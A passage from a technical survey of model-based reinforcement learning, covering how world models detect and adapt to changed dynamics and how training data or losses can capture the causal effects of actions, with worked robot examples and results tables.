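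The new dynamics are usually unknown, so Alegre and colleagues also compare the current model with a hypothetical one that misses every outcome by a set number of standard deviations. A running total of this comparison rises whenever the current model predicts worse than the hypothetical one. On a simulated running robot, their method detected disabled joints within a few steps. It treated wind as part of the normal conditions because the wind barely changed the dynamics, and this reduced reward only slightly.

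A large residual can come from a change in the environment or from a gap in the model's training data. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, trained an agent that always walked through a door from left to right. When the agent later started on the right, their detector flagged the back of the door, which had always been there. Training the agent from both sides raised the accuracy of detecting the real change, a disabled goal, from 49% to 91%. Ensemble disagreement can help distinguish the two causes. If disagreement was high before the action, the model probably lacked data, whereas if it was low, the environment may have changed or the networks may share a mistake.

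### What detectors miss

Zollicoffer and colleagues measure how far each new image moves a world model's latent state from its prediction. They derive the alarm threshold from the model, so it needs no tuning. False alarm rates were at most 1% in unchanged environments, but detection varied widely.

| Simulated robot and change | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, higher friction | at least 0.99 | 6 |
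| Walker, lower friction | 0.96 | 17 |
| Humanoid, higher friction | 0.85 | 19 |
| Humanoid, lower friction | 0.75 | 60 |
| Quadruped, lower damping | 0.51 | 90 |
| Quadruped, higher damping | 0.51 | 113 |

The detector was no better than chance on the quadruped, and on the other two robots it took longer to detect lower friction than higher friction.

Averaging the residual over all state variables can also hide a change. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a test in which a real model car had socks put on its rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, yet the averaged residual barely changed. The residual for angular velocity alone had a clear peak. If a car had 20 equally noisy variables, tripling the error in one would raise the average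 by only 10%.

Checking each variable separately causes more false alarms. Domberg and Schildbach use a limit of three standard deviations on their averaged residuals. With 20 independent Gaussian residuals, at least one would cross that limit on 5% of steps, or about once a second at the car's 20 steps per second. Requiring evidence to build up over several steps avoids most of these alarms.

### Forgetting old data

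After an alarm, the agent can retrain its model, but its stored data were collected under the old dynamics. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walker and compared three responses, each starting at the moment of the change. The table shows the average return over three runs that started from the same trained agent.

| Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
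|---|---|---|
| Keep training on all data | 268 | 256 |
| Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| Keep the model, discard old data | 323 | 459 |

Discarding old data was harmful after a milder change. When gravity increased by half, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off near 716.

In a separate test, Yang used a CUSUM detector to choose the timing. The detector responded 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change. It compares the model's loss with a moving average of recent values so that ordinary learning does not trigger it. This comparison could also cause it to miss a gradual change such as tyre wear.

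### Inferring the change from recent transitions

Retraining takes time. The car with socks needed about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes. A context-conditioned model can adapt much faster because it has already trained under many conditions. An encoder g turns the last K transitions into a context vector z, and the model uses z as an extra input:

z_t = g(last K transitions), next state ~ f(s_t, a_t, z_t)

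Suppose the warehouse robot trained on floors where braking lowers its speed by between 0.3 and 0.6. After braking nine times on the mopped floor, it can estimate the new effect with a standard error of about 0.03 and correct its predictions without changing any network weights. But this works only if its recent actions provide information about the friction, and a robot that has only coasted has learned almost nothing about braking. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He et al., 2026) therefore gives its world model a clip of exploratory interaction recorded in the new scene.

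Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) introduced CaDM, an influential early dynamics model that uses a context vector, in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the vector to help predict several future states and to help a second network predict each state from the one after it. This backward task was meant to stop the vector from fitting only the forward dynamics seen in training. On simulated robots with unfamiliar masses and lengths, CaDM lost less performance than ordinary ensembles or models that adapt by taking a few gradient steps.

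A context vector may also store irrelevant details, such as where the robot has been. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Gong and Tao, 2022) addresses this by swapping one vector for another, with the state and action held fixed, and measuring how much the predicted next state changes. If the model predicts with either vector that braking lowers the speed by 0.4, the two vectors probably come from the same kind of floor, so training makes them more alike. The method doesn't need labels for the training environments. It also makes vectors from the same trajectory more alike, which would be a mistake if the floor changed halfway through.

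A benchmark with varied physics does not always test context inference. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a hidden wind that blows an agent towards one wall. The agent's position then reveals the wind, so a separate context vector adds little.

### Lasting changes and brief disturbances

The robot also has to distinguish a wet floor from a single puddle. A model that adapts quickly will overreact to the puddle, while one that adapts slowly will keep predicting a dry floor when the whole floor is wet. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two memories of recent prediction errors. The fast memory fades by 20% per step, and the slow one accumulates errors without fading. A third memory shifts weight between three internal models according to how well each has been predicting.

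They tested the model on simulated robots with changing payloads, friction and motor strength. On each dataset, its average error over the next 40 steps was 16% to 34% lower than that of the best of ten other models. Across 1,586 lasting changes, its error fell by 59% within four steps, compared with 49% for the strongest competitors. The slow memory moved further after lasting changes but not after brief disturbances. They scored only the predicted states, so the results do not show whether a model's predicted uncertainty grows when it should.

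### Changes outside the training range

Suppose someone spills oil, and braking lowers the robot's speed by only 0.05. If the model can represent only effects between 0.3 and 0.6, its best estimate is 0.3. Further braking reduces the uncertainty in this estimate, but the residual stays at 0.25, or 2.5 standard deviations. On the mopped floor, residuals rise but return to normal as the context estimate settles. An engineer can therefore run CUSUM on the residuals that remain after adaptation and treat a lasting alarm as a sign that the change lies outside the model's range.

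Neural encoders do not have such a strict limit, and some extrapolate usefully. Luo and colleagues report that their context vectors generalise beyond the ranges of physical parameters seen in training. On a simulated cheetah with altered gravity, joint damping and body mass, Zhang and colleagues' model led its best competitor by 16% inside the training range and by 6% outside it.

### Planning with beliefs about the change

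A robot that suspects a wet floor still has to decide when to brake. In the planning framework of Ceriscioli and Mohan, each possible change σ is an intervention on the rule that generates one or more state variables. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state and the change. After taking action a and observing o′, it updates the belief by

b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) · Σ_s b(s, σ) · T(s′ | s, a; σ)

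where T is the transition probability under that change and O is the probability of the observation in the new state.

Suppose the robot stops before a line 90% of the time on a dry floor and 40% of the time on a wet one, and starts with a 5% belief that the floor is wet. One overshoot raises that belief to 24%, a second to 65% and a third to 92%.

Let q be the belief that the floor is wet. Braking late is worth 10 on a dry floor and −10 on a wet one, while braking early is worth 6 on either. The value of the better plan is

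max( 10 − 20q, 6 )

so the robot should brake early once q exceeds 0.2, which happens after the first overshoot. Each plan's value is a straight line in q, and the maximum of straight lines is piecewise linear and convex. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function keeps this shape for any finite planning horizon when the change is unknown. Standard planners for partly observed environments rely on this shape, so they still work. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no experiments.

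The robot may be unable to tell two changes apart unless it tests at a different speed. The first might turn 5/9 of stops into overshoots. The second, which is physically odd, might turn 2/3 of stops into overshoots and every overshoot into a stop. Both give a 40% chance of stopping at the usual speed. At a higher speed, where the robot would stop half the time on a dry floor, the first change gives a 22% chance of stopping and the second gives 67%.

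The update also assumes that the floor has been either wet or dry from the start and stays that way. After 100 typical brakings on a dry floor, the robot's belief in a wet floor is so small that, if someone then mops, it needs about 77 more brakings to reach even odds. CUSUM would need about nine to reach the earlier threshold, because its total never falls below zero. A planner could avoid the delay by including the possibility that the floor changes partway through. It would still need a hypothesis that fits the change, because a belief that covers only wet and dry floors cannot represent a broken brake.

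### What low regret implies about an agent's model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem assumes that:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This covers tasks such as classification but excludes ordinary Markov decision processes.
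- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, including hidden ones. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as setting the floor to wet.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. An agent that succeeds without being told also qualifies.

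The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions require exact coincidences.

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot must choose between soft tyres, which suit wet floors, and hard tyres, which suit dry ones, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. An observer who doesn't know the natural probability p of a wet floor tells the robot that someone will flood the floor with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a wet floor is then q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal robot switches to soft tyres when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2.

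A robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and 0.41, and the observer would infer a value of p between 0.16 and 0.24. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

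*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that brakes. Low regret in a single environment implies much less about what an agent has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an optimal agent that considers only immediate outcomes does not need to learn transition probabilities.

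None of these results shows that an agent can report its own uncertainty. Suppose one robot estimated p = 0.2 from 10 floors and another from 10,000. Their standard errors are 0.13 and 0.004, but both switch tyres at q = 0.375, so their decisions do not show which estimate is more reliable. The theorem also assumes low regret under all those interventions. Passing tests on dry and mopped floors does not meet that condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot's model is right about oil.

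## Training data that show what actions cause

A high uncertainty score can indicate that a robot may not stop in time on an oily floor, but it does not improve the prediction. That requires new data, or a training objective that gets more out of the old data. A planner uses the model to predict what will happen if the robot sets an action itself, so the most useful data show directly what happens when it does.

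### Collecting data with the current policy

The obvious remedy for a mismatch between training and use is to run the new policy, record what happens and retrain. Control engineers have long worked this way. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current model.
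2. Collect new transitions, half by running that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. Add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the model.

In the tray example, 5% of the logged pushes go right, and the model gives them a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.4, so the planner pushes right. If the exploration half keeps the log's mix, about 105 of 200 new pushes (52.5%) go right, and about 42 of those land in the tray. A model that fits these data predicts a success chance of about 0.4 for pushing right, and the planner switches to pushing left.

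The guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π′. Let c(π) be the largest density ratio between a policy π and the exploration distribution. If an engineer trains the model once on exploration data and the planner then finds the model's best policy, the return of π̂ falls short of that of π′ by at most

½ [ c(π̂) + c(π′) ] · H · ε

Here ε is the model's average one-step error on the training data, and H is γ / (1 − γ)² times the range of possible rewards. With the repeated rounds, the bound becomes

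c(π′) · H · ε

where ε is now the average error over the rounds, each measured on that round's mix of data. The term c(π̂) has gone. In the tray example, c is 20 for always pushing right and 1.05 for always pushing left. When π̂ pushes right and π′ pushes left, the factor in front of H · ε falls from 10.5 to 1.05.

The term disappears because half of each round's data come from the current policy. No state-action pair can be more than twice as likely under that policy as in the round's data, so the policy cannot exploit a badly modelled region without also producing data about it. But each round's model must make its predictions before that round's data arrive. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Then either at least one round produces a good policy, or no model of the chosen type fits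 the accumulated data and the engineer needs a more flexible type.

The exploration half of the data matters because an agent's own trials correct the model's estimates for actions it overrates, but not for those it underrates, which the agent avoids. If the model gave left pushes a 30% chance of success instead of the true 60%, the robot would push right, succeed 40% of the time and never collect the data on left pushes that would correct the error. Exploration supplies those data, but they need enough weight in training, because a model too simple to fit everything may fit a small share of the data poorly.

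Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter. The method learned to hover with each of three exploration distributions. A single round of training worked with only one of the three in each version of the task. An earlier algorithm that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved and then stalled.

The method has two drawbacks. The robot must carry out early policies while the model is still wrong, and the demonstrations can reintroduce confounding. In the example of the heavy and light blocks, a model fitted to equal numbers of pushes by the operator and by a robot that always pushes hard would estimate the success rate of hard pushes as 0.66 instead of the correct 0.70.

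### Exploring where the models disagree

An agent that doesn't yet know its task has no expert to copy. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, a method that lets such an agent choose its own data. It trains a latent world model and five small networks that each predict the features of the next image. The agent is rewarded for exploring where the five predictions disagree, as measured by their variance.

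The agent trains an exploration policy inside the world model to maximise this reward, runs the policy in the real environment, adds the results to its data and repeats the process. In the earlier example, it would choose push B over push A because the networks' predictions differ more for B.

This reward approximates the expected information gain, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. As data accumulate, the networks converge on the same average prediction and the reward fades, even where outcomes are noisy. Because the policy trains in imagination, it can also head for unfamiliar situations several steps away. A version limited to one step beyond its past experience did worse.

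Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using only camera images as input. After exploring without task reward, the agent received a reward function and trained a policy inside its model. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, which had received the task's reward throughout. The experiment also shows that data collected for one task can be too narrow for others. For running backwards or flipping, a model trained on Dreamer's data from running forwards was little better than one trained on random exploration data, whereas Plan2Explore's model supported all of these tasks.

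### Errors that the ensemble shares

Rewarding disagreement leads an agent only to errors that the networks do not share. Suppose all five networks predict that a hard push near the table's edge will move the block 10 cm, as the additive models did. The exploration reward there is close to zero, so the agent goes elsewhere. The data never include the block falling, so the networks keep agreeing. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors reliably only near the training data, where exploration is least useful.

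In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for the world model's prediction error instead of for disagreement. The policy plays Minecraft, and a world model with 1.3 billion parameters predicts the resulting video from the same actions. The reward increases with the difference between the predicted and actual video, so an error counts equally whether the model was confident or uncertain. The world model then trains on equal shares of these difficult trajectories and ordinary human play.

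The policy is also penalized for departing from human-like play. With a weak penalty, it learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large errors but taught the model little. Stronger penalties led to models with up to 8.9% lower error in predicted motion, on difficult trajectories discovered in other training runs, than a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. On three tasks absent from the training data, the reduction was about 4%. Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

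The agent can learn from a confident error only after reaching it, and the penalty limits which errors it reaches by keeping it close to human behaviour. Prediction error stays high where outcomes are random. PROWL lowers a trajectory's priority when the model's error on it falls, so a trajectory that no model could predict might keep a high priority indefinitely.

*PlayWorld* (2026) warns that, on real robots, an exploration reward that changes with every model update can be unstable and that its drift complicates safety monitoring. PlayWorld instead has a robot perform a wide variety of behaviours, which may include the push whose outcome the networks agree on but predict wrongly.

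### A few trials and many confounded records

Trials are free of confounding if the agent acts at random or uses only information that the model also receives. Running trials takes a lot of resources, but records of other people's behaviour are often plentiful. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* shows how to use both.

Its example is a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind learner cannot use the light, so A will work for it 60% of the time and B 40%. The learner has watched someone with normal vision who presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. In those records, A opened the door 77% of the time and B 80%, so a model fitted to them would predict a higher success rate for B, the worse button for the learner.

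The records still limit what the true values can be, as the FuzzyBear log did. On the 30% of visits when the person pressed B, A might always have worked or never have worked. In general,

p(a) · p(open | a) ≤ p(open | do(a)) ≤ p(a) · p(open | a) + 1 − p(a)

This puts A between 0.54 and 0.84, and B between 0.24 and 0.94. Suppose the learner now presses each button ten times and, by bad luck, each opens the door five times. The trials alone give no reason to prefer either button. But 0.5 is below A's range, so the learner raises its estimate for A to 0.54 and correctly chooses A. Without the records, the learner would need about 48 presses of each button for the true difference of 0.2 to be twice its standard error.

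The method fits a single model with a hidden variable z to both datasets, rather than calculating these limits explicitly. It marks each record as observed or experimental. Both kinds of record share the same rules for how the environment works, and they differ only in that the action may depend on z in the observed records but not in the experimental ones. Because the model is fitted to both datasets together, its predictions for the learner's own actions must also be consistent with the observed behaviour. The influence of each dataset depends on its size.

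The researchers tested this on the door and on another small problem, in which an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. With 512 observed records, the combined model needed fewer trials than a model trained on trials alone or one that pooled all the data as if there were no confounding. The proof that the method is correct assumes that z has at least as many possible values as the true hidden state, which is easy to arrange in a toy problem but hard to check for a kitchen full of objects.

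### Changing the loss instead of the data

If new trials are impossible, an engineer can still train the model for the actions whose outcomes it will have to predict. CURE's debiased training does this with ADIGen, a method by Kim and colleagues. The engineer first chooses a target distribution of actions π, which may differ from the logged distribution π_b. Weighting each record by π / π_b would make the log resemble the target, but dividing by an estimate of π_b is unstable. If an action's true probability is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, the weight is twice what it should be.

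ADIGen avoids the division by learning the weight α directly. It minimises

E_log[ α(x, a)² ] − 2 · E_target[ α(x, a) ]

where x is the observed scene. In the tray example, with a target policy that always pushes right, this is 0.95 α_L² + 0.05 α_R² − 2 α_R. The minimum is at α_L = 0 and α_R = 20, which are the correct density ratios.

The method also trains a preliminary outcome model and uses it to fill in the results of the target actions. The final model's loss then has two parts:

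- **Plug-in part:** the average loss on the outcomes that the preliminary model generates for the target actions.
- **Correction:** the weighted average, over the log, of the loss on each real outcome minus the loss on the preliminary model's outcome for the same action.

The same calculation works for a simple success rate. If the preliminary model predicts 0.9 for a right push, the correction gives

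0.9 + 0.05 × 20 × (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.4

so correct weights completely repair a bad preliminary model. If the weight is 16 instead of 20, the result is 0.5, an error of 0.1. If the preliminary model also improves, to 0.5, the result is 0.42 and the error only 0.02. The error is the product of the two mistakes (here, 20% of the preliminary model's error), so it vanishes if either component is right. Statisticians call this property double robustness. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the training of generative models, including video models. To keep the two components independent of the records they help to correct, ADIGen fits them on one half of the data, trains the final model on the other half, and then swaps the halves.

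The guarantee fails without overlap. If the log has no right pushes, the expression for the weights becomes α_L² − 2 α_R, which has no minimum because raising α_R always lowers it. The correction also has no right pushes to use, so the estimate stays at the preliminary model's 0.9. Overlap is harder to achieve in scenes with several objects, because the weights apply to combinations of actions and the ratios multiply across objects, as they do across time steps.

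ADIGen adjusts only for variables recorded in the log. In the 90/10 FuzzyBear log, it would still predict 0.85 for hugging unless the log includes the bear or the agent's intention. The paper is theoretical, so the CURE experiments are a better guide to the practical value of this kind of training. In those experiments, it helped on one task and hurt on another.

### Testing predicted effects against real ones

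A low average prediction error can hide mistakes about what actions do. In a short clip of a running robot, most of the next frame would look the same whatever the robot did, so a model can predict frames well and still get the action's effect wrong. In a navigation test reported in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an agent collided in 36% to 40% of episodes when it planned with an ensemble, but in only 16% to 20% when it used another model whose prediction error was about 30% higher.

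Vakalis tests predicted effects directly by running different actions from the same real state in both the simulator and the model, then comparing how much each action changes a chosen quantity, such as the robot's speed. Before this test, a simple readout must recover the quantity from the model's encoding of real images and detect the actions' real effect from the real final images. If either check fails, a wrong prediction could come from the readout.

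The table shows how well the readout recovered the real effects. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no effect. LeWorldModel and PreJEPA are world models that predict learned image features instead of pixels.

| Task and models | Readout given the real final images | Readout given the imagined final states |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, three LeWorldModels | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
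| Running cheetah, five PreJEPA models | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Spinning an object with a finger, three LeWorldModels | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

All eleven models did worse on imagined states than on real ones, but the extreme failure was mostly limited to LeWorldModel on the cheetah. Even there, the overall change in features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the small part of the change that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. A test that compared whole feature vectors would have missed this problem. LeWorldModel's cheetah scores are low even with real images, so the readout detected those effects only weakly.

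Some models do better on such tests. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, report that a model of a simulated two-legged robot predicted the direction and timing of the robot's responses to control changes absent from training.

### Two runs from one saved state

A simulator can turn this test into a training objective. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the simulator's complete state, including its random-number generator, and run it forward twice. One run starts with action a and the other with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action. If z^a and z^0 are the latent states that the two runs lead to, the model learns to predict

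Δz = z^a − z^0

To make this prediction, the model runs twice from the same history, once with each action, and subtracts one result from the other. The effect loss is the squared error of that difference. Resani and Shi add it to the ordinary prediction loss on both runs.

The two losses penalize errors differently. Errors of +0.3 and −0.3 on the two runs give the same ordinary loss as errors of +0.3 on both, but the error in the predicted effect is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second. The shared error is usually less harmful when the model is used to choose between actions.

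The extra runs could improve a model simply by adding data. The control model therefore trains on the same pairs, but as separate ordinary examples, with no comparison between the two runs. Any advantage over this control comes from the effect loss.

#### Results on a pushing task

Resani and Shi first fine-tuned an existing LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The block moved noticeably in half of the pairs. Compared with the control, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4%, from 0.213 to 0.153. The reduction was similar in all three training runs.

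Each model has its own latent space, so this figure does not show that the model predicts the block's movement better. To check that, the researchers converted latent effects into block displacements. On 5,000 new pairs not selected by outcome, the latent error was 11.2% lower than the control's, but the physical error was 3% higher when the block moved. When they trained and tested on action sequences from expert play, the physical error was 13.5% lower. The physical gain therefore depended on testing with actions like those in training, which is the usual problem of policy shift.

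#### What the effect loss costs

The second task, from the CausalWorld benchmark, was to push a block with a robot finger. The researchers generated three versions of the dataset and tested the models after changing the block's mass and friction. The table compares models trained with the effect loss to controls that were otherwise trained in the same way. "Factual error" is the error in predicting the outcome of the action actually taken.

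| Training | Factual error | Effect error with altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% to 53% higher | about 20% lower |
| From scratch, smaller weight on the effect loss | about 10% higher | about 13% lower |
| Fine-tuning a trained model | between 4% lower and 2% higher | about 13% lower |

Training from scratch made the model better at comparing actions but worse at predicting what happens after any one action. Fine-tuning avoided nearly all of this decline and kept about two thirds of the improvement in comparing actions. The tests with altered physics also removed a misleading visual cue present in the training data, so the improvement does not come only from handling new physics.

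More accurate effect predictions have not yet led to better plans. When Resani and Shi added the effect loss to an existing planner, the planner's success rate over 600 episodes stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

#### Where an action enters and how its effect spreads

In models that represent each object separately, the pairs can also show which object an action affects first. Resani and Shi tested this on a synthetic system with four objects arranged in a ring and three irrelevant variables that were correlated with the action. A model trained only to assign each action to a single variable picked an irrelevant one every time. When training also used the first response in each pair, the model identified the right object in 99.95% of cases.

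The order in which objects responded revealed the links between them, but only when the observations were frequent enough. If an effect passes from A to B to C between two frames, the data look the same as if A had affected B and C directly. In a similar system, a score for recovering the direct links (1 is perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.337 when four such stages occurred between frames. Ordinary prediction error barely changed, so it did not reveal this failure.

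#### Why the simulator must be restorable

Exact pairs require a simulator that can return to a saved state, because a real robot can never repeat a push from exactly the same state with the same noise. If the outcome of each push varies by 0.2 cm, the difference between two separate pushes varies by about 0.28 cm, and estimating an effect to within 0.02 cm would take about 200 pairs. Small differences in the starting position could also bias the result.

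Pairing does not remove all confounding either. Suppose the pairs use the actions that the human operator chose, the operator mostly used hard pushes on heavy blocks, and the model's inputs don't include a block's weight. The model then learns the effect of a hard push mainly from pushes on heavy blocks. To avoid this, the simulator has to run hard pushes from every saved state, whatever the operator did there.

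### What each method requires

| Method | New trials | What the data must cover | Hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection | Real trials in every round | Exploration data must cover a good policy | Can return through demonstrations |
| Exploration by disagreement | Many real trials, some in unfamiliar situations | Nothing in advance, but shared errors go unnoticed | Absent if the model receives everything the exploring policy uses |
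| Trials plus confounded records | A few real trials | The trials must include every action | Corrected, if the hidden variable is flexible enough |
| ADIGen | None | The log must contain the target actions | Remain |
| Do-JEPA | Two simulator runs per pair | Pairs must resemble the actions used later | Remain if they influenced which actions the pairs use |

None of these methods strictly needs the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. But if a program stored them, ADIGen's weights would not have to be learned from data. Reweighting could then also correct for hidden causes that influenced the action only through those probabilities, as it did in FuzzyBear.

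An engineer with both a simulator and a robot can fine-tune a dynamics model on paired simulated runs, then collect real data with the resulting policy. Paired runs are easy to produce in simulation, but if the simulator has the wrong friction, even exactly matched pairs will show the wrong effects. The real data would expose that error in the states the policy visits.
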